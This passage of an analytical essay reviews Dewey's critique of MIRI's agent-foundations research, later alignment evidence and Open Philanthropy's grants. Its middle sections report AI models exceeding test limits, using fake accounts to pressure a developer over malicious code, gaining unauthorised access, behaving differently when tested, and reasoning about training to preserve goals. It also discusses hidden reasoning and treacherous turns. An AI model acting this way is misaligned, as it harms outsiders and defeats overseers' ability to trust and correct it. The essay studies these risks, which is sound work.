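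Dewey granted that the complaint about scrutiny had some merit. But he found the arguments for Christiano's approach more solid than those for HRAD, even though Christiano was the only person making them. Dai answered that they might seem clearer only because nobody had yet forced Christiano to deal with the complications. Dai's point is a good reason to treat the 75% as tentative, but a weaker reason to favour HRAD, because years of criticism had not led to a detailed case for HRAD that persuaded Dewey.

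### Does human approval limit what AI can do?

One commenter worried that a system that depends on human approval could never become much wiser than the people approving. Christiano proposed that each system train a smarter successor. A person could spend an hour on a task and train an AI to do it in milliseconds. That AI could then spend an hour on a harder task and train its own successor, and so on. Each system would still reason in ways that people would endorse if they knew more and thought faster.

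This works only if the reasoning stays good through every round. Another commenter expected errors to compound, and suggested that people may be relatively safe only because their brains are limited, so amplifying their reasoning could make it dangerous. In *What just happened?*, Ngo agrees with Yudkowsky's objection that Christiano's scheme hides the hard part of the problem in how the many smaller reasoners interact.

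A 2026 post, *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, also rejects most of Christiano's proposals for supervising work that the supervisor cannot understand. It still defends the idea of an agent guided by approval, citing human pride as a real example. The idea may therefore remain viable without Christiano's sequence of successors, but that sequence was his answer to the worry about human limits.

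### Why the speed of progress matters

Tobias Baumann, another commenter, thought the choice depended partly on how quickly AI would advance. If progress is sudden, people may have only one chance to align a very powerful system, so they have more reason to get the fundamentals right beforehand. If it is gradual, they can test systems, see warning signs and try several remedies. Baumann considered a sudden takeoff unlikely and so favoured other research over HRAD, though without much confidence.

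Dewey did not accept that HRAD was the more principled option, even in the sudden case. He saw the choice as deciding which parts of a system's behaviour people should specify by hand and which parts the system should learn. He thought that trying to solve everything formally in advance might expose people to more risk.

Others pointed out that slow progress does not guarantee a warning. A misaligned system may cooperate for years because it needs people's help, and act against them only once nobody can stop it. One reply was that a system with many rivals might not expect to win in the end, so it might act early and reveal itself. But a system that values eventual control highly enough would wait even if its chances were tiny.

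So far, progress has been closer to what Baumann expected. Ngo credits Christiano with correctly predicting a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky originally did. The slower takeoff gave developers years of weaker systems to learn from, as Dewey's argument requires. But if AI speeds up AI research, there will be less time between a warning and the systems it warns about. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how far this was happening at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation, so outsiders will find it hard to judge how much time is left.

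### What developers built

Training on human feedback did become standard. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and asked which they preferred (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). The system learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots, with human feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, which led to InstructGPT and then ChatGPT.

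It also made the models more useful. Ngo cites OpenAI's report that its raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from a model more than 100 times larger without this training. Dai's fear that approval would make a system uncompetitive looks wrong for feedback on outputs, but it remains untested for the stricter scheme he and Christiano were discussing, in which overseers can reject a way of thinking even if it works.

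That difference also limits how much the success of human feedback supports Dewey's argument. He wanted people to approve the reasoning, but in the usual method they compare finished answers or actions, and the model can reach a good answer in any way that training happens to reinforce. This is much closer to the ordinary machine learning that Dewey contrasted with his proposal. Ngo argues that OpenAI's engineering work quickly diverged from the theory behind it. Christiano's case for safety relied heavily on imitating people, but the projects added rewards for approved outputs because those rewards improved performance.

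Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers could grade each step. Many safety researchers now regard this as risky. A model under pressure to write reasoning that looks good may learn to hide its real reasons, and overseers would then lose a useful way to catch misbehavior. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses how heavily written reasoning was exposed to grading, along with an episode in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Dewey assumed that developers could become confident they were training the real reasoning. If they can't check this, grading the written reasoning might make a system less safe.

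### How well has training worked?

By late 2026, developers had a great deal of evidence about models that learned from human feedback. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. One of its central claims is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without the company knowing.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light, since they worked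 only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. It is still directly relevant to Dewey's argument, which depends on people becoming confident that training has worked. Agreeing that the risk is low does not justify that confidence if the methods behind the assessment are in doubt.

Several incidents show what can go wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer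 to approve malicious code.

A model this capable had almost certainly learned that people would object to that. Christiano seems to have been right that a system can easily learn roughly what people want, but Mythos 5 went ahead anyway. In 2017, a commenter on Dewey's post had guessed that systems would probably learn to model human preferences and that the main difficulties would be motivation and reliability. Mythos 5 also failed to show the caution Dewey hoped for, since it involved an outsider when it could have stopped to ask first.

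Such behaviour may be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after being told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no further case as serious. The result is reassuring about one conspicuous kind of failure in the situations searched, but it is weak evidence of how a more capable model would act if it had a reason to avoid detection.

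Tests may also make models look better behaved than they are. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected alignment test results. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the UK institute's scenario, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test. If the two organisations with the best access to the evidence cannot settle this, a good test result is weak evidence that training has changed what a model is trying to do.

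A finding from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, is relevant to Dewey's exception for treacherous turns. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its present actions will affect later training, even though the tests did not mention training. In some cases it reasoned that a bad action now might make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do.

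The model appeared to think it was protecting goals its developers wanted. But a misaligned model could use the same reasoning to preserve its own goals by behaving well throughout training, and pursue them afterwards. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit developed from reasoning about how to earn rewards. If so, it came from the kind of training Dewey wanted to replace, in which people reward results and the system develops its own way of reaching them.

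The finding also supports his view that failures give early warnings. GLM-5.3 shows one part of a treacherous turn before anyone has seen a complete one, and researchers could see that part because the model wrote it down. A model that concealed its reasoning better might give no warning.

Dewey's preference for learning from humans over HRAD still looks right, because developers could use it and it produced systems that are mostly helpful. The evidence is much weaker for a 75% chance that learning from humans would leave little need for other theory. No one has shown that current training will keep far more capable systems aligned, and Dewey's stricter version of learning from humans remains largely untried.

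### Have the failures led researchers back to HRAD?

There is little sign of it so far. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed the cybersecurity incidents on poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm while pursuing a narrow task. It had described both problems in documents about earlier models, so researchers had noticed the failures early, as Dewey expected, but had not fixed them. Anthropic's diagnosis gives no particular reason to study logical uncertainty or the foundations of decision theory. Højmark and Newman likewise call for outside evaluators to examine models throughout training.

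Cohen and colleagues used Solomonoff induction to explain why fine-tuned models exploit their rewards, which comes closest to the process Dewey described. Ngo's interest in agent foundations is another sign, though he argues from the field's whole record rather than from one revealing failure.

This is only weak evidence that HRAD is unnecessary. Researchers at AI companies mostly know how to change training, monitoring and security, so they will tend to describe failures in those terms. Dewey had allowed for failures with no clear link to HRAD, and motivated reasoning could be an example. The incidents do not show whether better training data would fix it or whether a fix would require a deeper account of how an agent should reason about its own goals.

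One commenter suggested to Dewey that learning from humans might be the best route to HRAD itself, since limited AI systems could make much more progress on the theory than MIRI had. AI companies now use their own models in research, which makes this more plausible than it was in 2017. But researchers would have to judge whether the resulting theory was sound while relying on models whose alignment they could not yet confirm.

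## How did the critique bear on funding?

In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey weighed three things besides HRAD's 10% chance of being very helpful before he gave advice on funding: how far it would bring new people into the field, whether anyone else would fund it, and how readily it could use more money.

### From 10% to a recommendation

Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety to come from field-building, or increasing the number of people who know both AI research and its potential risks in depth. HRAD seemed to him much weaker for field-building than other safety research because few AI researchers had taken it up. He added that field-building only works with promising research directions, so he was not arguing for work that has no merit beyond attracting people.

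In a talk the same year, Dewey (2017) put the chance of transformative AI, with an impact at least comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, at more than 10% by 2036. Funders can't rerun the future to see which intervention works, but they can at least measure whether a field is growing. Dewey thought academic machine learning already contained people with the right skills, so Open Philanthropy was supporting professors, their students and workshops, and hoped to start a fellowship for PhD students. A major criterion for its work was whether it would be useful if general AI arrived within about 20 years, and the technical advisors judged that highly reliable agent design did badly on this.

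The other two factors favoured HRAD. AI researchers and other funders were likely to neglect it, so if it turned out to matter, Open Philanthropy's money would have made a difference that nobody else's would. MIRI could also expand with more money alone, whereas most technical safety grants took up a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time too.

Dewey was much more enthusiastic about funding other safety research, but he was still "excited to support at least some HRAD work". He wanted enough of it that researchers could keep testing whether it applied to advanced AI, others could come across it and perhaps become advocates, and people would be reasonably likely to find out if it was more important than it looked. He judged MIRI's existing size "approximately right" for this, and as far as he knew, MIRI's staff did not think it was too small to make steady progress. He was therefore ambivalent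 about recommending that Good Ventures fund an expansion.

This is mainly a case for paying to learn more, and it supports a minimum level of funding for MIRI more clearly than a maximum. Steady progress might also be too slow, because Dewey's 10% assumed that HRAD had reached maturity, and a smaller programme is less likely to mature before advanced AI arrives.

### Should a rich funder have given more?

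One commenter suspected that Dewey would have called MIRI's size about right whatever it was, and suggested that he imagine MIRI at half or double its size. If a topic has a 10% chance of being instrumental in preventing an existential catastrophe, the commenter wrote, the number of people working on it should be "as many as are available". Another commenter argued that Good Ventures should aggressively pursue every decent opportunity in AI safety, given its apparent wealth and the shortage of things to fund. This commenter could think of only three reasons for restraint: steering other researchers in unproductive directions, bad publicity and internal politics.

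Dewey's 10% was a chance of helping significantly, which is less than a chance of being decisive. A decision about expansion also depends on what the extra money would change. Suppose, purely for illustration, that doubling MIRI's size raised the chance of HRAD maturing in time from 20% to 30%. The gain in the overall chance that HRAD helps would be:

0.10 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.01

With a global catastrophe at stake, one percentage point would be worth far more than a few million dollars, unless the same money could do more elsewhere. Dewey said a shortage of staff time was limiting much of the other work, so funding MIRI need not have taken money from it. I think the commenters were right that his 10% estimate supported a larger grant, unless expansion had drawbacks besides the money. Open Philanthropy had named one such drawback in 2016, when it worried that a large grant would signal more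 confidence in MIRI than it had.

A month after Dewey's post, Victoria Krakovna (2017) gave another reason to support research that may well come to nothing, in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*. Because nobody knows what advanced AI will look like, she wanted research teams to start from different assumptions, so that at least some of them were more likely to be right. For example, researchers who expect future systems to resemble current ones have reason to experiment on current systems, while those who don't have more reason to work from first principles. She called MIRI's research "somewhat controversial" but useful, because no other group was exploring its combination of assumptions. A commenter quoted this passage in *Daniel Dewey on MIRI’s Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Dewey's post.

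Dewey had already accepted much of this, since a large part of his credence in HRAD came from the possibility that advanced AI would look unlike the systems of 2017. The portfolio argument justifies giving HRAD some money, but not any particular amount. Krakovna also listed assumptions that few people were exploring, such as that general AI would be made of many separately trained parts, whereas MIRI studied a single unified agent. By her reasoning, a first grant for work on one of these assumptions could be worth more than a bigger grant to MIRI.

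### What Open Philanthropy gave

In October 2017, three months after the post, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years. This came to $1.25 million a year, more than double the $500,000 it had given in 2016. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, had written in Open Philanthropy's late 2016 suggestions for individual donors that he tended to favour larger grants to organisations like MIRI than its other decision-makers did.

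Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives two main reasons for increasing the support sooner than expected. The first was a very positive review of logical induction, a result that Open Philanthropy had been unable to study as a paper in 2016. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety, considered outstanding by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors and by the machine learning community generally. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. The second reason was that Open Philanthropy had recommended several more AI safety grants since 2016, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach.

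After the review, Open Philanthropy remained sceptical that MIRI's approach was right, given the balance of its advisors' opinions and arguments. But it had become more confident of a weaker claim, that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", which someone with Dewey's 10% credence could accept. The review was also close to the kind of evidence Dewey had said might change his mind, strong advocacy from AI researchers. He did not know how many advocates it would take, and thought it would depend on who they were and why they were interested.

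According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), $1.25 million was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend each year. The increase depended on whether MIRI could raise the other half elsewhere, because Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of an organisation's budget so that the organisation wouldn't depend on one funder. Open Philanthropy was willing to consider giving more if MIRI could use the money well and find more outside support.

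There is no evidence that Dewey's post changed this grant or any other funder's. Open Philanthropy did not mention it among its reasons for the grant, and MIRI linked to the discussion only as further reading. If Dewey's ambivalence about expansion had been decisive, the grant would probably have been smaller.

Dewey also advised individual donors, and his suggestions changed. In late 2016 he listed MIRI first of two organisations working on AI risk. He praised its readiness to use money and thought some people in the field should concentrate on how standard approaches could go wrong. MIRI cited his evaluation as an endorsement in its fundraising. A year later, in Open Philanthropy's next set of suggestions, he listed MIRI last of five options and referred readers to earlier write-ups. He did not say the order was a ranking, and nobody seems to have recorded whether donors followed it.

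Open Philanthropy kept increasing its support. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records a two-year grant of $2,652,500, made in February 2019 and topped up that November, to supplement the 2017 funding. Open Philanthropy saw the pros and cons much as before, but a committee now set the amount by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy also recommended $150,000 for a MIRI programme to help programmers and other technical people move into AI safety.

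In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $7,703,750, and the committee again set the amount. MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the rest of the 2019 money came to $4.38 million a year for two years, roughly 60% of its predicted budget. The annual amount was nearly nine times the 2016 rate, and the share of the budget exceeded Open Philanthropy's usual limit of half. Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI from 2016 to 2020 totaled about $14.8 million.

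Almost all of this money was general support for MIRI, so it also paid for work outside HRAD. One of the reasons Dewey relayed to donors in 2016 was that some of MIRI's researchers had moved to an agenda focused on machine learning. The 2019 grant also supported internships, workshops and a summer fellows programme. The larger sums therefore show that Open Philanthropy became more willing to support MIRI, but not that it became more confident in HRAD.

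### Did Open Philanthropy follow prestige?

Richard Ngo revived the dispute in August 2026, arguing that Karnofsky had dismissed MIRI's warnings for years largely because few impressive experts endorsed them. Karnofsky changed his mind after prominent people praised Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but directed most of the money to prestigious institutions instead of the people who had made the case first. By Ngo's count, Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2017 included $3.75 million for MIRI, almost $10 million for groups at universities and $30 million for OpenAI, which gave Karnofsky a seat on its board. Ngo thought MIRI's foresight showed a deep understanding of the problem, and that a funder willing to take long shots should have given it more than enough money.

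Ngo saw Dewey's post as part of the same pattern. He thought Dewey gave MIRI little money mainly because HRAD had little support among AI researchers, and was therefore deferring to people who did not yet take the risk seriously. Ngo also thought that keeping MIRI at its existing size while the rest of the field grew very quickly had made it a small part of the field it founded.

By Ngo's figures, MIRI received about 9% of the 2017 funding. The grant to OpenAI accounts for most of the imbalance, and without it MIRI's share is about 27%. In his 2017 talk, Dewey described that grant as an active partnership to pursue better outcomes from transformative AI. This sounds more like an attempt to gain influence over a leading developer than deference to its reputation, though the two motives are hard to separate.

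Ngo is right that Dewey's case for field-building depended on what AI researchers in general found interesting. Open Philanthropy's stated reasons also give Ngo some support. It cited the logical induction reviewer's standing in machine learning as one reason for the 2017 grant, and in 2016 it had held back out of concern about how a large grant would look.

But Ngo's account misses much of Dewey's reasoning. Among outside opinions on HRAD's merits, Dewey gave the most weight to those of the four technical advisors, who already took the risk seriously. He also had his own arguments about whether the theory would apply to real systems. The field-building argument doesn't require trusting machine learning researchers' taste, because funding HRAD would have been a poor way to recruit them even if they were wrong to ignore it. Dewey also treated their neglect as a reason for Open Philanthropy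 to fund HRAD, since others probably would not.

Ngo's point about MIRI's share of the field is harder to answer. Dewey asked whether MIRI was big enough to keep making progress, but did not discuss what would happen as the rest of the field grew. He hoped other researchers would encounter HRAD and become advocates, which is less likely if they enter a field where almost everyone does something else. Ngo thinks Open Philanthropy's money even shaped what people count as alignment research. When a commenter blamed the field's dependence on one major funder, Ngo replied that the bigger problem was how strongly this funder's agenda conflicted with that of the field's founders.

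The direct effect on MIRI's budget was probably modest. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $1 million a year less than the largest grant it considered, and the 2017 grant closed most of that gap. If Open Philanthropy's caution did lasting damage to HRAD, the damage more likely came from the growth of other research than from a shortage of money at MIRI.

Wei Dai, who had criticised Open Philanthropy's choice of advisors in 2017, thought Ngo was too generous to MIRI. He argued that people are generally bad at strategy, and that this included MIRI. It had planned for a small team, possibly with just one philosopher, to build an AI system that would improve itself and remain friendly to people. More money in 2016 would have funded an attempt to do this.

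Ngo asked for evidence that this was still the plan in 2016. He also argued that MIRI's strategy would fail gracefully, because its first step was to solve agent foundations rather than spend heavily on systems nobody understood. If that step succeeded, MIRI would understand agency much better and be less confused about what to do next.

Dai replied that MIRI had stated the plan in about 2013 and that he did not remember MIRI clearly retracting it until much later. A former MIRI researcher had also told him that MIRI was recruiting people for a serious push towards general AI. He acknowledged that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards systems designed for a limited task. This is weak evidence about what a larger grant would have paid for, particularly since Open Philanthropy expected the money to fund a few more researchers.

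Dai's example still weakens Ngo's argument from foresight, because an organisation can be right about a danger and wrong about how to deal with it. Ngo's reply contains a better argument for funding MIRI generously. If research on agent foundations fails, the main loss is the money and the researchers' time, whereas a grant to a company building advanced AI may also speed up the technology the funder is worried about.

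### MIRI's later course

MIRI said the 2020 grants put it in an "unexpectedly good position to grow and support our research team". Besides Open Philanthropy's support, it had received $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. In January 2024, it announced that policy would be its first priority, followed by communications and then research. It had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it now campaigns for an international halt to the development of AI smarter than people.

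Some agent foundations work has continued with corporate support, such as the 2025 extension of AIXI by a team mostly at Google, but that support does not depend on MIRI's case for highly reliable agent design as safety research.
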